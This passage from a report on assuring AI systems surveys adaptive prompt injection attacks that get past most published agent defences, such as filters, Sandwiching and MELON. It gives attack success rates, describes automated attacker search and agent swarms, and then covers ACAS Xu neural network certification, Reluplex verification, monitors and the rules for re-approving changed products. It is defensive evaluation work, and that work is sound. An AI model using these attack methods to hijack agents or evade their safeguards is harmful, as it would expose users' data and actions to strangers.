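Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Three others train the model on examples of attacks, and four use a separate classifier as a filter to label text as safe or unsafe. The last two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. One, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls.

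Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Static attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks with injected text, had succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model. Adaptive attacks on the model succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel had reportedly caught almost every attack in its original tests, which included some adaptive ones, but the new attacks bypassed it every time.

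For the defences that could be tried on AgentDojo, the researchers used an automated search. One LLM proposed injected texts, a second one scored the results, and the first then tried to improve on them, with up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Protection | Static attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
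|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both stopped every static attack, so a tester who used only those attacks would have rated them as perfect. GPT-5 Mini also resisted every static attack, without any added protection, but the adaptive search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. PIGuard was the most resistant in the table, but it reduced the agent's useful work by nearly half.

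The study left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text cannot change such a plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues add that these designs suit only some tasks. Their results are therefore evidence only against defences that depend on how a model reacts to text.

### What human attackers added

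More than 500 people also took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They faced 40 challenges and could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know which defences were in place. Between them, they beat all 40 challenges.

The search and the competition had 29 scenarios in common. The search broke 69% of them, and the participants collectively broke all of them. Three participants tried all 29, and only the best of them, who broke 75%, did better than the search. Much of the group's advantage probably came from having many people try different ideas, while the search made a single run at each scenario. Still, people broke every scenario that the search did not, so an automated test that finds no attack does not rule out a successful one.

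The competition's average success rates can also be a poor measure of security. Only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, but an attacker needs just one success. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was higher with Spotlighting (44%) than without it (29%). This is weak evidence that Spotlighting helps attackers, because participants' skills varied widely and the scoring rewarded them for resubmitting shorter versions of a text that already worked.

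### Static attacks as a regression test

A fixed set of attacks is still worth keeping as a regression test because it takes little effort to run after each change to the model or the prompt. Adaptive attacks are less suited to this because the attacker may take a different route each time, so a worse result may reflect the attacker's luck rather than the change.

Passing a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of security, partly because developers know what is in the set and may have trained against it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a staged test that began with existing attacks and ended with an attacker that rewrote its text for ten rounds to get past the specific defence. One filter had a noticeable failure rate only in the final stage.

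Repeating the fixed attacks more often would not solve this, because the formulas for repeated runs do not apply to an attacker who abandons attacks that fail and refines those that nearly worked.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how much attackers gain by reusing what has worked before. They set 16 cooperating AI agents to attack a model in 100 simulated scenarios. In one experiment, the attackers ran on Gemini 4 Argon and began with no stored strategies. Within 150 queries per scenario, they broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios. When they could save whatever worked and reuse it in later scenarios, they broke it in 95%.

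A stronger model also made a stronger attacker. The next table gives the share of scenarios in which the attackers succeeded, this time with a prepared list of strategies:

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
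| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the model under attack in all three columns. A tester who used only Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker and stopped at 150 queries would have given it a perfect score.

These figures probably overstate the risk to a finished product. For the Gemini models, the researchers switched off all protections outside the model. They also counted an attack as successful if the model made any specified tool call unrelated to the user's request. Most of these calls were harmless, and a model might refuse a harmful one. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless calls to test whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, not whether it recognises danger. They point out that harmless steps can add up to an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

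### Figures from 2026 system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, documents that describe the tests of a new model. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the results varied widely with the task. According to VentureBeat, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model used extended thinking and operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

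Some later models did much better. The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute run a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART), which measures how often attacks succeed after repeated attempts. For Claude Mythos Preview, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the model's card, gives a success rate of 0.1% after one attempt and "near-zero" after 100, across 19 scenarios. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the June card that in coding tests, an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark.

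OpenAI added results to GPT-5.6's model card in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. It failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach an agent built into a mail program or a build pipeline. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

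The models can't be reliably ranked by these percentages because they come from different kinds of tests. The 0.05% is for messages typed into a chat, the 0.41% is for coding tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon's 34% is for scenarios with a harmless goal and no outer protections. The companies also differ in what they disclose. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported ART results after one, ten and 100 attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks, and Google had published no prompt injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

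A low attack success rate on a public benchmark can also reflect the age of the attacks. Gray Swan ran a competition in which people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing, and no model was immune. Kurakin and colleagues report that less than 1% of the attacks carried over from that competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these attacks are a fixed set, which the people who wrote them no longer adapt to the newest models.

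Claims that a model is the most secure so far compare it only with its predecessors. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (May 2025) described Gemini 2.5 as the most secure so far. By October, the adaptive search had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro without added protection in every scenario.

### Filters and training raise the cost of an attack

Filters and training models against injections are still worthwhile despite the retests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successful search for a working attack typically took 13 queries without protection and 46 with the PIGuard filter. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who probably account for most attempts. Training seems to have helped more. Willison (2026) writes that it appears to make attacks "much harder to pull off", and the gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon supports this.

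Defenders can also argue that adaptive tests give the attacker too much of an advantage. The automated search received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, whereas a stranger who emails a company usually cannot see how its agent reacted. Somebody who sends hundreds of variants may also be noticed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists limiting queries and detecting unusual activity among the defences against adaptive attackers.

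Both points matter much less for a commercial product than for a private system that outsiders cannot buy or copy, because an attacker can get an account with the product and practise there unobserved. Keeping the defence secret doesn't help much either. With one model, the search broke MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about how MELON works, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it works.

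A trust boundary has to hold against people who are trying to cross it, including people with better tools than the tester had. A filter or a trained model can become less protective when a stronger attacking model comes out, even if the product has not changed. An approver can reasonably assume that such measures make successful attacks rarer, but they are not a sufficient reason to give an agent access to something that a stranger must never control. Despite the progress in training, Willison would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, and he notes that 6,000 failed attempts are no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker.

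Deterministic safeguards are better candidates for a boundary. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model under nine different defences. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This was a favourable case, since code can easily search for a secret whose exact text is known, and a paraphrased confidential email would be harder to detect. It is also unclear how well code that checks an agent's actions will resist a strong attacker, which *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) called an open question in June.

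### What a test report should state

An approver cannot tell from "2% of attacks succeeded" alone whether the figure applies to the system awaiting approval. The report should first state what the attacker knew and could see: the defence's design, its filter scores, the model's reasoning, or only the final answer. It should also name the model or people that carried out the attack, because the results for Gemini 4 Argon depended so much on this.

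A test report should state how many attempts the attacker had per scenario and whether the success rate counts attempts or scenarios. In a test with 200 attempts per scenario, a success rate of 0.41% could mean that one attempt in 244 worked, or that the attacker succeeded at least once in only one scenario in 244. The second would be a far better result for the defender. If the attacker could use lessons from one scenario in the next, the report should mention that too.

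The report should give the model's exact version and the settings that could change the outcome, including the temperature, the amount of thinking allowed, the tools connected and the safeguards switched on. A result from a coding environment is of little use if the product will operate a computer screen, as the card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. The report should also give the number of ordinary tasks the agent still completed and how often it asked the user for approval, because a filter that blocks almost everything would otherwise look excellent.

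Testers also have to check that the successes they count are real. An automated attacker can learn to raise its score without succeeding, as happened in the tests of one of the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues therefore verified all their attacks by hand.

Testers should fix the stopping rule in advance. If they stop whenever the results look good, they can make almost any defence appear sound. Kurakin and colleagues stopped work on a scenario when an attack succeeded, the agents used up their queries, or they reached an overall limit on time or cost. Recording such a rule lets testers state a result in a form that an approver can use. In this case, 16 agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, unable to see the target's reasoning, broke the same model in 34 of 100 scenarios within 320 queries each, with all outer protections off.

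## Aircraft collision avoidance: replacing a lookup table with a neural network

Researchers built an experimental neural network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network avoids two problems that make AI agents hard to test. Its input is seven numbers, not text that attackers can reword without limit. Its training ends before it flies, so it can give the same output for the same input every time, whereas an agent's answers often vary from run to run. It still needs a new safety argument because the evidence for the software it would replace does not cover what the network has learned.

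### From two gigabytes to 2.4 megabytes

ACAS Xu issues advisories to help its own aircraft avoid another, called the intruder. For horizontal manoeuvres, there are five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The choice depends on the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

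The designers worked out these choices in advance. They modelled an encounter as a series of states in which each advisory leads to other states with known probabilities. A computer then calculated a score for every advisory in every state, and these scores make up the lookup table. In flight, the software finds the states nearest to the sensor readings and picks the advisory with the best score.

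The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), even a version 180 times smaller, with five scores for each of 120 million states, needs over 2 GB. That was too much for certified aircraft computers, which had room for about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. In 2016, Julian and colleagues therefore proposed approximating the table with a neural network. The network in the 2018 paper has about 600,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and takes up 2.4 MB. The operational system still uses tables.

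The network chose a different advisory from the table in about 2% of states, or about 2.4 million. Agreement was lower where it mattered more, at only 90% to 94% of the states in which the table advised a turn. But a difference is not always an error, because the table's advice jumps from one state to the next, while the network's scores change smoothly between them. In one simulated encounter, the network issued an alert seven seconds earlier than the table and so avoided a near-collision.

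A single large network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, each for a different combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and these were slightly faster than the table. They then compared the versions in 10 million simulated encounters:

| Version | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Probability of reversing an advisory |
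|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| Final set of 45 networks | 1.45 | 3.1% |

Part of the first set's problems came from conventional code that nobody had changed. Before choosing an advisory, ACAS Xu adjusts the scores so that designers can tune its behaviour. After a strong turn, for example, it lowers the score for "clear of conflict" so that the alert does not end too early. The networks had been trained to exaggerate the best advisory's lead so that it stayed in first place, and the same adjustments were now often too small to change which advisory was chosen. Because the old code depended on the size of the gaps between scores, a test that compared only the recommended advisories before adjustment would have missed this problem.

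Julian and colleagues retrained the networks, taking the adjustments into account, which solved most of the problem. The remaining difference in near-collisions is too small to show that the networks are safer than the table, and the networks still reverse their advice slightly more often.

### What DO-178C asks for

Aviation authorities judge software on board aircraft mainly by the standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Each piece of software has a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Developers write down what the software must do, break that down into detailed requirements, and record which requirement each part of the code serves. Reviewers can use this record, called traceability, to find the code behind any requirement or to check why any line of code is there.

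The developers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every decision both ways. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

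Coverage measurements can reveal when tests have not exercised a conventional rule. If a program contains the line `if distance < 1500: turn()`, a test with an intruder 5,000 feet away never reaches `turn()`, and the coverage report shows the gap. A neural network's code has almost no rules of this kind. It multiplies inputs by parameters, adds up the results, replaces negative sums with zero and repeats this for the next layer. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

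Code coverage does not measure the network's parameters, which hold what it has learned. If training had in effect set the alert distance to 150 feet instead of 1,500, the same lines would run in the same order and coverage would still be complete.

Traceability fails too, since the value of any one of the network's 600,000 parameters cannot be traced to a requirement, and each parameter influences the network's advice in a great many encounters. Although nobody wrote the table's 600 million scores by hand, each score belongs to one identifiable encounter, so an engineer can look it up, question it and correct it without affecting any other entry.

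Engineers could recover part of the old argument by rounding the network's inputs to the table's states and checking all 120 million cases. But they would lose the smooth behaviour between states, which Julian and colleagues credit for some of the network's better results.

### What Reluplex proved

Tests and simulations check only the inputs they are run on. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced a method for proving that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range, and tried it on the prototype ACAS Xu networks.

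Each of these 45 networks has 300 neurons in six layers. A neuron calculates a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. If the set of neurons that output zero is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which the decades-old simplex method can handle. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 combinations, far too many to try one by one.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, which is a set of values that satisfies the network's equations, stays within the permitted range of inputs and violates the desired property. At first, some neurons may break the ReLU rule, and the algorithm repairs them during the search. It considers a neuron's two possibilities separately only when it has to, which is often rare enough to make the search practical. If the search shows that no counterexample exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including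 those between the table's states.

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues examined concerns a head-on encounter. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about three degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. Reluplex proved that 42 of the 45 networks never advise "clear of conflict" under these conditions. The proof does not cover an intruder at 1,400 feet or show that the networks advise turning the right way.

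Katz and colleagues checked many of the other properties on only one network each. For some properties, the solver found counterexamples or ran out of time.

A proof is also useful only if it proves the right property. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the ten properties against the original tables, one for each previous advisory. Four of the ten failed in at least one table. Some of these failures do not contradict the earlier proofs, which covered only certain previous advisories. But engineers still have to decide whether the reference system is wrong in those encounters or the written property is. Traceable requirements would normally have settled this before anyone wrote code.

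### Proofs about exact numbers

Reluplex models the network with exact real-number arithmetic, while an aircraft computer rounds after almost every operation. If two advisories have nearly equal scores, rounding can reverse their ranking. Rounding also makes an LLM's answers vary with server load, but an aircraft computer that always adds in the same order would make the same error every time, so repeating the test would not expose it.

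The verifier's own calculations can also contain rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit these errors. Jia and Rinard searched efficiently for inputs that disproved a verifier's claims about a trained network, and built networks that led another verifier to a wrong result. They tested claims of robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer, rather than the ACAS Xu proofs. They concluded that a reliable verifier has to model the rounding in both the network's calculations and its own, or at least allow a safe margin for it.

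Even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly may prove a property of the ideal network that the installed one lacks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) makes this argument with networks designed to detect the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Such a fault is much less likely to arise by accident, but a supplier could plant one.

Aviation can handle this better than most industries because it controls the computer that runs the network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects that computer's hardware and software to match those validated during certification. Any change requires an analysis of which evidence the applicant must renew.

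### What verification has achieved since

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark for verification tools, and newer tools need only seconds to answer many questions that took Reluplex hours. Researchers have also begun to work on other kinds of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

These methods do not carry over easily to an LLM, partly because of its size and partly because its inputs are harder to specify. Engineers can describe a head-on encounter with a few numerical ranges, but nobody has a comparable description of every email that contains an instruction from a stranger.

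The most useful recent result for ACAS Xu itself may be one that doesn't use a neural network. Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables into binary decision diagrams, which reach an advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests and store identical branches only once. Each table shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB and still gave the same advisory in every state. The researchers confirmed this by running the generated code on every entry, so they tested the actual program rather than an idealised model of it.

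They also tested five of the older networks against these tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states that needed no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those that did. This comparison is probably too harsh on the networks. These tables have almost four times as many states as the one Julian and colleagues described, and some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tables.

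The diagrams store only the winning advisory and omit the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to avoid several intruders at once. For a single intruder, though, they offer nearly all of the storage saving without an approximation that needs justifying. Assessors should check whether conventional software could do the same job before considering how to approve the AI component.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

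Neither Europe nor the United States has finished its rules for AI in aircraft. EASA (2026) published its first proposal in November 2025, partly to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. This proposal sets general standards for all of aviation, and a second will apply them to individual fields. The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026, but EASA had not responded to the comments by September, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

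In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it does not permit learning during operation in certified environments, so developers must train a new version on the ground and introduce it through a documented change. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA will at first reject AI components at levels A and B, the two most critical.

The joint standard ARP6983/ED-324 is meant to provide for trained models what DO-178C provides for conventional code. It covers data selection, training and checks on the finished model. Developers must also show that the model performs as well on the aircraft's hardware as it did where they trained it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing the standard, describes a first edition limited to models that no longer learn and to levels no higher than C. The two bodies planned to publish it in June 2026. In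 early December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. Its first example resembles the ACAS Xu proposal, because Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to replace a calculation that needed too much computing power. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who makes the decision. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at level D. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Collins and the FAA worked for more than a year on what would count as evidence, and the FAA approved the resulting method.

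The FAA also has doubts about the joint standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the agency thinks the draft has too much about how developers build a model and too little about evaluating the finished model. It wants measurements such as the expected error and the effect of a small change in the input. The criticism is fair, because the first set of ACAS Xu networks came from a careful process and still did worse than the table in simulation. But measurements on a finished model cannot reveal a gap in the training data if the test data has the same gap.

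### Security as a separate process

DO-178C protects against developers' mistakes, and a separate standard, DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe), covers attacks. Applicants following DO-326A work out how deliberate electronic interference could endanger the aircraft, judge how serious each case would be, and show that the protections work. They must also define which systems are inside the security boundary and what connects to them.

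Adding a neural network changes what needs protection. Anyone who can replace the network's 2.4 MB parameter file can change the aircraft's behaviour without changing any code. Replacing the old table would have had the same effect, so existing protections such as digital signatures on data files can cover the parameter file. The training data and training tools now need protection too. In this case, tampering with them would be fairly easy to detect, because engineers can compare the network's output with the table it was meant to copy.

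The inputs are harder to protect. Five of the seven describe the intruder or its position relative to the aircraft, and some of this information may come from the intruder's own radio transmissions. A false transmission could mislead the lookup table too, but an attacker with a copy of the network could also search for encounters in which its advice is wrong, much as adaptive attackers search for wordings that get past a filter. A low collision rate in random simulations is weak evidence that such a search would fail. A Reluplex-style proof is much stronger evidence because it covers every input in its range.

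Applicants have little guidance on how to combine the two processes. The first edition of ARP6983/ED-324 excludes information security, and EUROCAE lists a separate report on the subject, which is also still a draft.

### A monitor that can overrule the network

Aircraft designers can also limit how much depends on a network by letting conventional code check it during flight and overrule it when necessary. They call this form of deterministic safeguard run-time assurance. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the aircraft maker Joby Aviation described the aim to a conference panel that Evans reported on: if the model fails, the aircraft detects it, alerts the pilot and "falls back to a safe mode". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, assessed this approach among others and recommended further research on real-time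 monitoring.

Researchers have designed such a monitor, called a safety net, for ACAS Xu. Engineers compare the network with the table in advance and keep the parts of the table where the network is unreliable. In flight, conventional code checks whether the current encounter falls in one of those parts and, if so, uses the table's advisory. Boniol and colleagues report that each of their tables needs at least 65 MB of storage, compared with about 0.5 MB for the networks alone. All five tables would need at least 325 MB, more than the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues considered practical for older aircraft computers.

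With a monitor, much of the safety argument moves to code that DO-178C suits well. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither EASA nor the FAA relaxes the requirements for a network just because it is part of a larger system.

A monitor works best when there is a harmless action to fall back on. A mail program can refuse to send a message, but an aircraft on a collision course has no such option, because flying straight on may be the worst choice. The monitor therefore needs good advice to substitute for the network's, so the safety net keeps parts of the table. The designers also have to prevent rapid switching between the network and the table, which could produce an instruction to turn left followed by one to turn right. If the monitor uses the same sensor data as the network, a false position will cause errors in both, and detecting it would take an independent source such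 as a camera or a separate radar.

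## Rules that decide when a changed product needs a new approval

Makers of approved products who add an LLM assistant have to work out which evidence to renew, much as an aircraft maker does when it changes the computer running an approved neural network. The answer depends on the product and where it is sold. An assistant that can act on what it reads will usually need some new assessment under the rules for medical devices, US government cloud services, products sold in the EU and Common Criteria certificates. But the rules differ on who does the assessment and whether it must come before release. Most of them are also poorly suited to cases where a supplier later changes the model.

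### Medical devices in the United States

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. After clearance, the maker must submit a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this test to software.

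RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, summarised the criteria in the 2016 draft, which the final version kept in substance. A software change likely needs a new 510(k) if it could cause or modify a "hazardous situation", requires a new measure to control a risk, or affects how the device works clinically. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity typically doesn't need one. The maker applies the criteria itself. If it decides against a submission, it keeps its reasons on file, where the FDA may see them only during an inspection.

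Suppose a maker adds an LLM assistant to a bedside monitor that displays a patient's heart rate and sounds alarms. If the assistant can change the alarm limits, the maker almost certainly needs a new 510(k), because a wrong limit could prevent a life-saving alarm from sounding. The maker probably also needs one if the assistant only summarises the night's alarms for the morning shift, since a nurse may rely on a summary that leaves out an important alarm.

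The answer is less certain for an assistant that only answers questions about the manual. The maker could argue that the assistant has no effect on the monitor's clinical function, but a nurse who asks how to pause an alarm could get instructions that switch it off. The test also concerns harm to patients. An assistant that might leak medical records without affecting care could therefore pass it, in which case privacy law would matter more than the 510(k) rules.

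### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Makers of devices with AI functions can ask the FDA to approve some future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. Under the current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker should explain how it will manage data, retrain the model, measure performance and release updates. In the impact assessment, the maker has to weigh the benefits and risks of each change and consider how the changes affect one another.

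For instance, the monitor's maker might plan to retrain a detector of dangerous heart rhythms on data from more hospitals. The maker could promise to release the new version only if it misses no more of those rhythms than the old one on a fixed set of recordings.

Such a plan is unlikely to cover a new LLM assistant. The FDA expects the planned changes to be specific enough to test and to keep the device within its intended use, and a maker can hardly describe in advance everything a general assistant will do. The maker of an older device without a plan would also need a new submission to get one, because the FDA authorises the changes as part of a marketing application (Ropes & Gray, 2024).

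A plan could be more useful once the FDA has cleared the assistant, because it might allow the maker to replace the model if the new one passes agreed tests. But a fixed set of injected instructions would be a poor test, since many defences that stopped such sets failed against attackers who adapted their methods. The plan would need to specify an adaptive attacker and how many attempts it gets. It isn't clear whether the FDA would accept a test whose result depends heavily on the attacker's skill.

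### Cloud services for the US government

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US federal agencies, used to make providers request permission for significant changes. In February, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced the wide release of a process in which providers notify their customers instead. The new process will become mandatory in 2027. Services certified under the older route, called Rev5, have until 1 June to comply.

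A significant change is one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", in the definition that FedRAMP takes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out how providers must classify such changes:

| Category | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Certification class change | Moving the whole service to a different class | Get a new assessment |
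| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches | No formal notice |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects customer data differently | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, then report after finishing and after verification |
| Adaptive | More models in an approved AI service | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |

The adaptive example applies only if the additional models do not expose federal customer data to new services. The transformative example is "a new AI-based capability that impacts federal customer data in a different way" from what the service already does.

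If a provider adds an assistant to a document store and sends the documents to an outside model company, the change is clearly transformative. The answer is less clear if the model runs on the provider's own servers and reads only files that the user could already open. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot is a good reason to reject any argument that such a provider handles the data much as before, because the attack worked without breaking any of the user's permissions. However, FedRAMP's two examples of a "different way" are integrating a third-party service and training on customer data, which concern what happens to the data rather than who can influence the software that reads it.

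FedRAMP normally does not have to approve a change before release, even a transformative one. It recommends an independent review beforehand only where a security decision needs human validation. It can require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval in advance. Otherwise, agencies receive notices of the change and must judge for themselves whether they still accept the risk.

NIST is writing guidance that could help them. Its "overlays" will adapt SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls on which Rev5 certification is based, to AI. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026 because an executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but no public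 draft.

In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first two drafts by the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended in June. The volume on AI agents is the last of five, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027. The outline covers predictive AI, such as models that forecast when a machine will fail. In it, NIST warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior", and NIST would widen the impact analysis that organisations do before changing a system. In October, FedRAMP tied its own step for classifying changes to the same impact analysis control, so providers may eventually have to consider a model's behaviour when they classify a change.

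### Substantial modification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Two EU laws require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but they define the term differently. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers most hardware and software with a data connection, though not medical devices, which have their own law. Under the CRA, a change is substantial if it "affects the compliance" of the product with the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the maker had the product assessed.

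A substantially modified product counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment, which the manufacturer can carry out itself for most products. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance the European Commission adopted in July, notes that the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on anything the change does not affect. Anyone else who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a consultancy that adds an AI assistant to another company's program may have to do the assessment.

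According to Recital 39 of the Act, reproduced by Prighter, "the addition of new features typically leads to a broader attack surface". Its example is a new input element that requires the maker to ensure adequate input validation. An accounting program might add an LLM assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. The assistant fits this description, but its input is much harder to validate than a form field. The invoices also become a new kind of input, even though the program has always stored them.

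Adding the assistant is therefore very likely to be a substantial modification, however small the change. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, explains that even a persistent login or a diagnostics export can matter if it exposes new data or adds an interface. The uncertain cases are assistants with few powers, such as one that runs on the user's own machine and only rewrites text the user has typed.

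The need for a new assessment can also depend on how the maker sells the assistant. Under the Commission's guidance, editions of a program with different components or enabled functions count as distinct products, and so do modules that customers can buy separately. A maker that sells the assistant as a paid add-on may therefore need to assess it as a separate product, even if the assistant does not substantially modify the accounting program.

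When makers do the assessment, they cannot simply tell customers to accept the remaining risk. SCHUTZWERK gives the example of a control interface without authentication, which a maker cannot excuse with a note to "operate in trusted networks only". If a stranger's invoice could make an AI assistant prepare a false payment, a warning to check every payment would probably be just as inadequate. According to Orrick, a maker that cannot control a risk by other means may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

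None of this requires a new assessment yet. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. SCHUTZWERK notes that those other duties will apply to products already on the market by then only if they are substantially modified afterwards.

Orrick adds that modifying such a product does not require the maker to bring the whole of it into compliance. The two accounts are compatible if the maker must deal only with the changed part and whatever it affects. But an assistant connected to every function of a program may affect all of it, and makers of older products will need legal advice on this point.

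Makers also have a reason to release before this date, because later downloads of the same software version do not count as new placements on the market. A version with an AI assistant that went on sale in November 2027 could apparently stay outside the main requirements until its next substantial modification, while an identical version released a month later would have to meet them.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

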